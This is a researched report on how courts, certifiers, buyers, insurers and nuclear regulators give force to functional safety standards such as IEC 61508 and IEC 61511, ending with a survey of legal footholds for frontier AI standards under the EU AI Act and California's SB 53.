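The usual authority on industry practice is an American shipping case, *The T. J. Hooper*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1932. Whitney's *Case brief* recounts that in March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two of the coal barges that two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing from Virginia to New York. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Some tugs then carried radios and others did not. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and it is for courts to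 decide what care requires.

Claimants usually cite the case against firms that defend a lax industry custom. A chemical company could not excuse the lack of a trip by showing that its competitors had none. But the reasoning also helps some defendants. If industry custom does not bind a court, a committee's recommendations hardly do either, and the court may find that a firm using a different method was careful enough.

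Whether a standard records good practice accurately depends partly on who wrote it. In *Fayerweather v. Menard*, a Wisconsin court noted that the American standards were for voluntary use and that there was evidence that the committee was not a broad cross-section of interests. In Bhoodai's case, by contrast, ISO's procedures counted in favour of its standards. IEC 61508 comes from a similar international process, which would probably count in its favour too.

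Following the wording of IEC 61508 may not be enough to protect a company in court. Ladkin (2019), in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards*, points to the clauses on sabotage and hacking in the 2010 edition. They require a company to identify such hazards if they are reasonably foreseeable, but only recommend analysing the threat and writing security requirements. The standard never explicitly requires the company to act on the threat. Ladkin is an engineering specialist, not a lawyer, but it is hard to imagine a court excusing a firm that found a serious threat and left it alone because the standard used "should" instead of "shall".

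Parties often dispute whether a standard applies. Several American courts have excluded workplace rules from cases against manufacturers because the rules bind employers. A valve maker could object in the same way to IEC 61511, which is mainly for the companies that design and run plants. A standard's date can also limit its use as evidence. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Similarly, an owner who installed a trip in 1990 did not breach IEC 61508, which did not yet exist, but might still be negligent for failing to review the trip later.

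Even a clear departure from the standard may not be negligent. IEC 61511 has hundreds of requirements, and a missing signature is less serious than a missing valve. The firm may also have used another method that worked as well. American courts make an exception, called negligence per se, when a statute or similar rule requires a specific precaution and the claimant is among the people it protects. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a company's breach of a government permit had this kind of effect, while the industry standards in the case remained ordinary evidence. A permit that requires a plant to follow ISA 84 could therefore make a departure from it much more damaging in civil court.

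The last premise, causation, is where a shortfall in SIL can be least useful to a claimant. Suppose the vessel's trip had to have a failure probability of at most 0.005, and its owner installed one with a probability of 0.0075. The trip fails and the vessel bursts. If every failure of a compliant trip would also have been a failure of this one, the chance that a compliant trip would have failed too is:

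0.005 ÷ 0.0075 = 0.67

The claimant has to show that the departure more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, the vessel would probably have burst anyway. If the installed trip had a failure probability of 0.02, the result would be 0.25 and the claimant's case would be much stronger. In practice a court would want to know why this particular trip failed, and a missed proof test is easier to connect to an accident than a poor average failure probability.

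### How far compliance protects a firm

Following an official code is a strong defence in Britain. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011) reports that Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989 and suffered hearing loss from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice had set the limit at 90. The Supreme Court had to decide whether employers who kept within that limit were liable for hearing loss before 1990. By three votes to two, it restored the trial judge's decision, which had largely favoured the employers (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2011).

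Lord Dyson, one of the majority in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), said that following a relevant code is often a defence to negligence but does not necessarily settle the matter. Heavy lobbying may have weakened the code, for instance, or the code may have fallen behind scientific knowledge. Courts can therefore still make the kind of criticism that Hand made of the tug owners.

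Unlike the 1972 code, IEC 61511 was written by a private body, although this matters less because HSE recognises it as relevant good practice. It also has no equivalent of the code's 90-decibel limit, because it leaves the tolerable frequency of an accident to be set elsewhere. A British operator can therefore rely on the standard more safely to defend how it built and tested a trip than to defend how much risk it chose to accept. In a civil claim, the operator does not have to prove its case as it would in a prosecution, because section 40 of the 1974 Act applies only to criminal proceedings.

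Pennsylvania goes to the opposite extreme in strict liability cases. Michael Sullivan fell from a mobile scaffold made by the Werner Company and claimed that its design was defective. Werner wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold met government and industry standards. The lower courts did not allow this, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed in December 2023.

Werner argued that Pennsylvania's test, which weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, invites the jury to consider whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably, and that compliance is relevant to that question (DLA Piper, 2024). Justice Mundy rejected this argument in *Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court* (2023), reasoning that evidence of compliance does not prove any characteristic of the product and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to what a standards body would think.

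That reasoning works better for a certificate than for the calculation behind it. A statement that an interlock "meets EN ISO 13849-1" reports someone else's opinion, but an estimate that its safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours is about the interlock itself. A jury weighing risk against usefulness would want to know that estimate. A builder sued in Pennsylvania could presumably still offer the failure data without mentioning the standard.

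The decision is also narrow. Only three justices joined the lead opinion, and a fourth agreed with the result but thought the record inadequate to resolve the legal question, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*. Chief Justice Todd dissented in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) from what she saw as a categorical ban on standards evidence. Only one other state has a similar rule. Courts elsewhere often admit such evidence in design-defect cases, but the jury can still find the product defective.

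Some states give compliance more weight by statute. Michigan presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the product met relevant standards issued by a federal agency, though the claimant can rebut this. Texas has a similar presumption for mandatory federal standards, and its Supreme Court has let a claimant rebut it with evidence that a standard did not adequately protect the public. A private standard such as ISO 13849-1 would not normally qualify unless an agency had adopted it. Compliance with private standards can still reduce what a losing defendant pays, because courts often treat it as a reason not to award punitive damages.

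### What the Buncefield judgment decided

The defendants in the Buncefield case admitted before the trial that the control room supervisor had been negligent. Much of the trial was about whether Total or Hertfordshire Oil Storage, its joint venture with Chevron, was liable for that negligence. Justice Steel held that Total was liable.

Steel also considered whether Total's head office had been at fault. The parties agreed that best practice was API 2350, the American Petroleum Institute's document on preventing tanks from being overfilled. Under API 2350, a depot should plan each delivery, have written procedures for it, and never use the alarms as a routine signal to stop filling. The Buncefield depot had no adequate written instructions for filling tanks, and staff had filled them up to the high-level alarm on more than 20% of occasions.

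There had also been a warning in August 2003, when a gauge stuck on a different tank and the level rose about four metres before the independent switch closed the valve. Staff reported the incident, but head office did not respond.

Total argued that the supervisor knew the job and that written instructions would have made no difference. Steel disagreed, because without written procedures managers had no standard for training staff or checking their work, and because Total had not called any of the supervisors to give evidence. He found that the lack of an adequate system was one of the causes of the explosion, and that head office was to blame for it.

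But the judge would not let the parties treat API 2350 "as if it were a statute or regulation". The standard covers everything from a single unmanned tank to a large depot, so he applied it with common sense and adapted its fill levels to the alarms Buncefield had. A British court would probably treat IEC 61511 in much the same way.

Steel made no finding on the failed switch, the part of the case most closely related to IEC 61511. Total settled its claim against the manufacturer, TAV, during the trial. Motherwell, which had maintained the switch, was in liquidation and took no part. Chevron had earlier argued that the switch's failure was not a cause, and Steel would not let it change position once TAV and Motherwell were out of the case.

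### Why functional safety standards seldom appear in judgments

Parties have rarely argued over IEC 61508, IEC 61511, ISA 84 or ISO 13849 in published decisions. Hurwitz and Lu describe cases about products such as ladders, bicycle helmets and forklifts, but no dispute over IEC 61508. They write that courts ask whether carmakers followed ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, but cite no decision for this.

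Settlement is probably the main reason. A trial over a safety instrumented system needs expensive experts on both sides, so the insurers who pay for them usually have good reason to settle. Disputes between plant owners and their contractors often go to arbitration, which is normally private.

In the United States, workers' compensation also keeps many cases out of court. An injured employee receives set benefits without proving fault, and in return generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. Plant operators, who have most of the duties under IEC 61511, therefore seldom face their own workers in court. The workers may sue equipment makers instead, but those suits can fail for much simpler reasons. In 2019, a federal judge dismissed one robot maker from a lawsuit over a death at a Michigan car parts plant because none of its machines were involved (Queen, 2019, *Robot Maker Escapes Liability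 In Fatal Auto Factory Accident*).

The standards may affect claims despite the shortage of judgments. An expert's report that a trip missed its required SIL could raise the price of a settlement considerably, but most settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so a company that sells only the program for a safety controller can be liable as the program's manufacturer.

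Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and they cannot claim for property used only for professional purposes. A worker injured when a trip fails could use it to claim against the controller's maker, but the plant's owner could not use it to recover the cost of a wrecked vessel.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 10, however, a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

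- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to.
- The product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements in EU or national law that are meant to protect against the kind of harm the person suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Some cases are so complex that the claimant would face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link. The court must then presume either or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely.

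Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption about mandatory requirements. Suppose interlock B from the earlier comparison, which reached only PL b, injures someone on a machine that needed PL d. The builder has departed from EN ISO 13849-1, but the mandatory rule is requirement 1.2.1 of the machinery law, that faults must not lead to hazardous situations. The injured person has to show a breach of that requirement, and the departure from the standard would be good evidence of one. The departure alone would probably not trigger the presumption even though listed harmonised standards have been part of EU law since the *James Elliott* ruling, because they are still voluntary.

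The disclosure rule may matter more in practice. Following the standard leaves a builder with calculations and test records that a court can order it to produce. These will help the builder if they are sound and the claimant if they are not. Complying with a voluntary standard is also not a complete defence. The Directive excuses a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement, but a builder who could have chosen another design cannot easily argue that the law required this one.

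EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most were slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the progress of the 27 member states in late summer as follows.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| First steps, but no published draft | 7, including France and Ireland |
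| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to finish in the autumn. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also apply the Directive, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not have to.

National laws will differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" rule, which could make the rule easier to use against the maker of a complicated safety system. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person will probably have to rely on the old national law at first, because a directive normally creates no obligations between private parties until the state has put it into national law.

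## Certifiers, buyers and insurers as private enforcers

A court usually considers a safety trip only after it has failed, but certifiers, buyers and insurers can put pressure on its maker or owner years earlier, each in a different way.

- Certification: an outside firm examines a product, or a company's procedures, against the standard and issues a certificate if satisfied. Its only sanction is to refuse or withdraw the certificate.
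- Purchasing: a buyer makes conformity a term of the contract, and can reject the goods, withhold payment or claim damages if the supplier falls short.
- Insurance: an insurer that dislikes a plant's safeguards can charge more, attach conditions or refuse cover.

A certificate compels nobody on its own. It gains force when a buyer insists on it or an inspector accepts it as evidence.

### What a SIL certificate covers

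IEC 61508 does not require an outside certificate. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) points out that the standard has no rules on certificates, so anyone may issue one in any form. If a maker claims that a part conforms, the standard requires a safety manual with the information an engineer needs to use the part safely. The standard also requires an independent assessment of functional safety, but the assessors may work for the maker if they are separate enough from the design team.

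A good certificate, read with the manual, gives the part's failure data, including the rate of hidden dangerous failures. It also grades the maker's design process. This grade, called systematic capability, sets the highest SIL of any function in which the part may be used. The certificate and manual also state the conditions of use, including temperature, configuration and how often the owner must test the part.

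A component's certificate cannot cover the complete safety function on site, because the maker does not know which other parts the customer will connect or who will maintain them. Strictly speaking, a "SIL 2 valve" is only a valve that may suit a SIL 2 function. The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Senior Manager's hymn sheet* (2017) warns managers that a set of "SIL 3" parts often reaches only SIL 1 or SIL 2 when connected.

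A certificate can be worthless for a plant that doesn't meet its conditions of use. In Process Engineering's *SIL certs can seriously impair plant safety* (2008), an engineer describes a contractor that wanted to use a "SIL 2 certified" controller at an oil terminal. According to the safety manual, the reliability data assumed 16 hours of use a day, five days a week, or 4,160 hours a year. The terminal ran continuously, or 8,760 hours a year. The engineer had no usable data for the controller, but senior managers insisted that the certificate was enough.

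### Three certified parts that miss SIL 2

Suppose the pressure vessel's trip has one transmitter, one set of logic modules and one valve, all certified for use up to SIL 2. The failure rates below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), which took the logic figures from product certificates and the others from field data collected by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The owner tests everything once a year, so each average probability of failure is again about half the yearly failure rate.

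| Part | Hidden dangerous failures a year | Average probability of failure | Band for that figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | SIL 2 |
| Logic | 0.00016 | 0.00008 | Better than SIL 3 |
| Valve, with its actuator and solenoid | 0.0184 | 0.0092 | SIL 2 |
| Whole trip | 0.023 | 0.0115 | SIL 1 |

Every part is good enough for SIL 2 by itself, but the probabilities add up to more than the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. The valve accounts for four-fifths of the total. Testing it every six months halves its share:

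0.0022 + 0.00008 + 0.0046 = 0.0069

That is within SIL 2 but above this vessel's limit of 0.005. With the same certificates, the total falls to about 0.0046 and the trip passes if the owner tests the valve every three months, but the total rises to about 0.039 if the owner tests it only at a shutdown every four years.

Some plants cannot shut down often, so they may test the valve by moving it only part of the way. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses an invented valve with a probability of failure of 0.032 when fully tested every four years. A partial test every three months cuts this to 0.015. More frequent partial tests could never bring it below 0.014, because some faults appear only when the valve closes completely.

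Redundant components help more. The 61508 Association's example, with three transmitters, duplicated logic and two valves, has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0013. This rises to 0.0034 when the calculation allows for faults that the tests miss and for more failures that disable several transmitters at once.

A maintenance engineer who knows only that a part has a certificate can easily invalidate such a calculation. An article in Process Engineering describes one who replaced a failed "SIL 2 certified" transmitter with another maker's, also certified to SIL 2. When a safety inspector asked how the test interval had changed to suit the new transmitter, the engineer did not understand the question.

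### Who certifies, and who checks the certifiers

*Certification*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists TÜV Rheinland, exida, UL and Sira among the certifiers, and notes that manufacturers may also certify their own products. These certifiers need no government appointment to issue a SIL certificate, unlike the notified bodies that examine some machinery.

Certifiers can seek accreditation, in which a national body checks their competence and impartiality, normally against the standard ISO/IEC 17065. UKAS is Britain's accreditation body, and ANAB accredits certifiers in the United States. Accreditation has a scope and an end date. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* for UL, for example, covered the company's functional safety schemes until 1 December 2025 and was valid only with a current document setting out the scope.

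Certifiers do not need accreditation to issue IEC 61508 certificates. The 61508 Association thinks some unaccredited certificates are good and some accredited ones are poor, since accreditation bodies visit only occasionally and check samples. Certifiers also interpret the standard differently. According to Intertek's *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026), there is still no single worldwide scheme for certifying products to the standard, and certificates vary in depth and clarity. Intertek has a commercial interest in this view because it sells reviews of other firms' certificates, but the Association, whose members include certifiers, agrees that no globally recognised approach exists.

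The British CASS scheme (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems) is meant to reduce this variation. Its templates divide the standard into "targets of evaluation", each listing the clause it covers, the evidence an assessor should look for and guidance for different SILs. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* describes the aim as a shared interpretation of the standard that does not depend on one assessor's preferences. At SIL 3, the templates call for independent oversight of the certifier, such as UKAS accreditation.

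HSE took part in the meetings that produced the software templates but, according to a footnote, does not formally endorse them. Its participation does not commit inspectors to accepting a CASS assessment as "appropriate and sufficient evidence that software is safe", and they may consider anything else they find relevant. An operator therefore cannot end an inspection by producing a CASS assessment, although the assessment may contain answers to many of the inspector's questions.

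### The seller pays the certifier

The manufacturer usually hires the certifier, then uses the certificate to sell the product. The 61508 Association accepts that this is a commercial relationship and recommends that certifiers safeguard their impartiality. A manufacturer that dislikes the result can also write its own "certificate". exida's *To accept or not to accept* describes companies that did this instead of improving the design after they failed exida's audit.

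The failure rates on certificates are the best evidence of a problem with certification. *IEC 61508 Product Approvals*, which Summers wrote before the 2010 edition of the standard, cites a sample of pressure transmitters whose makers claimed three to ten times longer between dangerous failures than users had recorded. An article in Control Global quotes SINTEF's finding that makers' estimates of failure rates are often a tenth or less of those in general data handbooks. exida has seen claimed dangerous failure rates 500 times lower than those in field data from process plants. One valve actuator certificate described in exida's *Too good to be true* implies a single dangerous failure in more than 37,000 years.

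Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. Certifiers usually calculate failure rates from a product's design, and Rockwell Automation notes that such an analysis may leave out blocked pipes, corrosion and vibration, which maintenance records include. Some rates also come from tests that operate a device millions of times in quick succession, which is a poor way to predict whether a valve will close after standing still for a year. SINTEF attributes only 30% to 50% of hidden dangerous failures in sensors and valves to random hardware faults, so the field rate would be two to three times higher than even a perfect calculation of those faults. That accounts for some of the transmitter claims, but not for a factor of 500.

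Summers also found analysts counting failures in ways that favored the product. The standard lets a simple device without a backup serve in a SIL 2 function if at least 60% of its failures are safe or detected. One maker's valve fell just short at 59.2%. The analyst then counted "no effect" failures, which do not stop the valve from working, as safe. This raised the share to 80.9% without any change to the valve. The standard's 2010 edition excludes such failures from the calculation.

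*Using Credible Failure Rates for SIS Ensures Process Safety* (Summers, Goble and colleagues, 2023), a conference panel of two consultants and two engineers from operating companies, took as its premise that many failure rates from manufacturers and certifiers were still too low, especially for valves. *SIS Design with Credible Failure Rates* (2023), a paper at the same conference, adds that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 made this problem more serious. That edition relaxed the rules on spare hardware on the assumption that reliable failure data now existed, so a false rate has more influence on the design.

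In the worked example, suppose the valve's certificate gives a tenth of the field rate. With yearly tests, the calculation becomes:

0.0022 + 0.00008 + 0.0009 = 0.0032

The trip now meets both SIL 2 and the vessel's stricter limit on paper, but in service its probability of failing on demand would still be about 0.0115, and the vessel would burst more than twice as often as its owner tolerates.

exida responded by separating the two things a certificate covers. When it checks a safety function, it accepts any accredited certifier's judgement of the design process, but it accepts failure rates only if they fall within limits drawn from field data, many of which it publishes. That is a sensible rule, though exida competes with the certifiers it criticises. Goble, who wrote it, was also on the 2023 panel. Intertek's advice is to ask for the assessment report behind the certificate. Both replies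 leave much of the checking to the customer.

There is also evidence in favour of certification. NEI (2021), the American nuclear industry's trade association, cites research on software-based control platforms designed to the standard's requirements for SIL 3. Over 1.6 billion hours of operation, the researchers found no evidence of a software fault that disabled several channels together. NEI wanted regulators to accept certificates, so it was not neutral, but the finding is impressive. But it concerns logic, which was already the most reliable part of the trip, and offers little reassurance about valves.

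### How a purchase order passes the standard on

IEC 61511 does not require certified devices, but many engineers think it does because they have seen the requirement in so many specifications. Risknowlogy's *IEC 61511 Does NOT Require SIL-Certified Devices* traces the requirement to plant owners and engineering contractors, who seldom have the time or expertise to assess every device. The standard also allows evidence from the maker's field data or the user's own experience, but a small plant rarely has enough records of its own. Risknowlogy is a certifier, so it had little to gain from saying that certification is optional.

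Buyers' demands change what suppliers do. ABB, which makes control and safety systems, wrote that many major clients were specifying IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as a "contractual requirement", and set out to obtain accredited certification in response. A supplier under such a contract has to ask its own suppliers for evidence, so the standard can reach a small valve maker that has never dealt with a safety regulator.

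What the buyer receives depends on the wording of the clause. A clause saying "All devices shall be SIL 2 certified" would accept the trip in the worked example, which reaches only SIL 1. A more useful clause would state the failure probability of the whole function, the test interval and the operating conditions, and entitle the buyer to the reports. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Purchasers Hymn sheet* (2017) tells purchasing departments not to buy a component without its reliability report or an equivalent, even if it has a certificate. They should also ask for evidence that the supplier manages functional safety properly, which the standard does require.

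The French nuclear industry has a more precise model. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022) describes how French companies use an industry code called RCC-E to define requirements in contracts. One of its routes lets a plant rely on a SIL certificate for a simple digital device. The certificate must cover the exact version supplied, and the required level rises from SIL 1 to SIL 3 with the importance of the device. This route excludes certificates based on past use and also requires an audit of the designer.

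A buyer's access to safety evidence also depends on its bargaining power. Some makers of process equipment issue certificates but refuse to release the reports behind them, citing commercial confidentiality. In American aviation, by contrast, Guerra and colleagues found that aircraft makers' contracts normally give them full access to how a supplier developed its software. The aviation market is large enough to justify the supplier's effort, and the aircraft cannot be approved without that evidence. A chemical plant buying six transmitters has much less bargaining power.

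Large plant owners can also specify the source of the failure rates used in SIL calculations. Equinor, which runs Hammerfest LNG, recommends SINTEF's data handbook for its SIL calculations because it considers the figures realistic for its own installations, according to SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment*. An optimistic failure rate from a manufacturer therefore does little to help it sell to Equinor. Equinor helped build the handbook, but few buyers have enough equipment in service to do the same.

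### What a property insurer asks for

FM, formerly FM Global, insures industrial property and publishes its engineering advice as data sheets. Sheet 7-45 covers safety controls, alarms and interlocks. In *FM Global to the rescue once again with their Data Sheet 7-45* (2021), the safety consultancy SAFTENG recommends the sheet to plants under the American PSM standard as a free basis for the written management programme that most of them lack. A companion sheet, FM's *Process Safety* (2018), extends chemical-industry methods, including layers of protection, to other sites with significant risks.

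Buyers can also pass these sheets on to their suppliers. The Florida utility JEA published FM Global's *Gas Turbines and Generators* (2022) as "Attachment 8", apparently to a set of procurement documents. If a contract requires a supplier to follow such an attachment, the insurer's advice binds a company that the insurer does not cover.

It is much less clear whether premiums or cover depend on following sheet 7-45. Insurance terms are mostly confidential, and there seem to be no public figures on what a plant saves by complying or loses by refusing. Given its own interest, an insurer would probably care a lot about whether a trip exists and less about its exact SIL. Suppose a burst vessel would cost the insurer £20 million and the trip is needed once in ten years.

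| Protection | Expected cost to the insurer each year |
|---|---|
| No trip | £2,000,000 |
| Trip with a failure probability of 0.0075 | £15,000 |
| Trip with a failure probability of 0.005 | £10,000 |

The insurer has strong reason to insist on a trip, but the improvement from 0.0075 to 0.005 saves it only £5,000 a year, which might not pay for an engineer to check the calculation. A property insurer also does not bear the full cost of deaths and injuries, which most safety functions are mainly meant to prevent.

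### Does private enforcement work without law?

Supporters of private enforcement can point out that a certification industry grew up around IEC 61508 even though the standard doesn't require certificates. Contracts can also cover details that no statute would, such as the software version in a transmitter, and a buyer can revise the terms for the next order.

But the buyers in these examples had legal duties of their own. A British operator that asks for evidence of conformity with IEC 61511 knows that HSE may ask for the same evidence, and French nuclear operators answer to a nuclear regulator. Their contracts therefore show how buyers can pass a legal duty on to suppliers, but are weak evidence of what buyers would do without one. A fair test would compare similar plants in places with and without such a duty, and nobody seems to have done this.

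Private parties can also agree to do less. The buyer may waive a clause to save money or time, and people living near the plant have no contract to enforce. At Buncefield, even a legal duty did not make the depot's operators demand competent work from the firm that fitted the switch, and they would probably have demanded even less without that duty.

### Nuclear regulators and SIL certificates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has formally used private certificates. A nuclear plant that wants to use an ordinary commercial device for safety must first show that the device is as good as one made under a nuclear quality programme, a process called dedication. Because testing is not enough for software, the plant must also examine how the maker developed it, which requires specialists and the maker's cooperation.

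NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) accepts a SIL certificate as evidence on that point. The Federal Register (2022) carried the notice of the final guide in November 2022. The text that the NRC prepared for its advisory committee that September attached several conditions:

- The certifier must have accreditation from a body within an international recognition agreement. The NRC knew of unaccredited certifiers and did not endorse them.
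- The industry must observe the certifier's process every three years.
- The plant, or the company dedicating the device for it, must confirm each certificate with the issuer, in case it is expired or fraudulent.
- That company remains responsible for its decision, even if it shares the work of checking the certifier with others.

NRC staff watched ANAB accredit exida in 2021 before reaching this position. The certificate replaces only part of the dedication process, and the plant must still verify the device's physical properties and performance. NRC guides are not binding, so the plant may use a different method.

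Regulators and plants elsewhere give certificates different weight. The rows below are based on the work of Guerra and colleagues, who found no industry that relied on a certificate without further review.

| Country | Use of a SIL certificate in a nuclear plant | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | With the safety manual, usually enough to support the case for a commercial device in a less critical role | A suitability analysis, plus an assessment of the supplier for critical uses |
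| France | Supports a special route for simple devices | An audit of the designer |
| Canada | Supports one of four routes | An assessment for the particular application |
| Britain | Helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient | An assessment of how the maker developed the device, plus independent checks |
| Sweden | No formal role, though makers of certified devices have more documents ready | A separate justification for each device, with most weight on operating experience |

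The Swedish row describes one plant's process, since each Swedish plant has its own. Engineers at that plant would find a certificate more useful if it were based on the device's operating history, but the French code excludes certificates of that kind. A manufacturer that sells the same transmitter in both countries may therefore need two sets of evidence.

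## Legal footholds for frontier AI standards that exist or are proposed

The NRC can accept a SIL certificate as evidence because a binding rule already requires nuclear plants to prove their equipment is good enough. Frontier AI has fewer binding rules and no single standard like IEC 61508 for them to cite. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that could give a safety standard legal force, and members of Congress had put forward three major federal proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and control its models' risks.

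### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems such as those in machinery. Under Article 53, a company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

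Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
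- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

The second is a general safety duty. Like requirement 1.2.1 for machine controls, it contains no number and doesn't define how much mitigation is enough.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the first one with advice from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

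The code requires every signatory to the chapter to consider four risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The developer must compare its model with capability tiers defined in advance, apply safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must usually let independent evaluators test the model. The code leaves the developer to set the tiers and the acceptance criteria. IEC 61508 similarly leaves the tolerable frequency of an accident for someone else to set.

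Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, and under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that it might ask the provider for more information than it asks of signatories.

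The Commission could strengthen the code under Article 56, which lets it approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not specify whether an approved code would bind companies that never signed it.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were also absent from the list. Article 55 applies to all of these companies if they supply a model with systemic risk in the EU, so a company that refuses to sign still has the same duty, although what it has to prove changes.

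### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into compliance.

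The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, so they would have to use national law or the new Product Liability Directive, since the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

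### Harmonised standards, common specifications and the Digital Omnibus

Article 40 of the EU AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to AI, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. This route has had little practical effect for frontier models. The Commission's original request to the European standards bodies, from May 2023, covered high-risk systems but not general-purpose models.

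Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and Cenelec is drafting the requested standards. It missed its first deadline, April 2025. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first of the standards to reach public enquiry, in October 2025. That month, CEN and Cenelec agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote so that the main standards could be ready by the end of 2026.

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself, on much the same conditions as under the Machinery Regulation, and these can also cover general-purpose models. A provider who departs from them must justify that its own solution is "at least equivalent". That test resembles the British one for firms that depart from relevant good practice, but is in the legislation. A developer that disliked a common specification would have to show that its safeguards were as good as the Commission's, not just that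 its model was safe.

The late standards also delayed the law. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in products to August 2028. The Commission gave the lack of standards as one of its main reasons for proposing the delay. It kept August 2026 as the start date for its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so frontier developers had to comply without a harmonised standard, and the code served as the substitute.

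### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

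The law names no standard. A developer might cite ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, or the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. It might also cite technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer could probably satisfy the clause by writing that it had considered all of these and adopted none, because the clause requires a description of the company's approach. But the state could argue that "incorporating" standards means adopting at least part of one.

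A company's own promises bind it more tightly. Suppose its framework commits it to having outside experts use a published protocol to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, and it then releases a model without the test. No other part of SB 53 requires that test or protocol. But the company has failed to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So a voluntary standard can become enforceable in California once a developer firmly commits to it in its framework.

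The company can also remove the commitment without permission, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not keep claiming to use a protocol it had abandoned. The law does not impose a general duty to make models safe.

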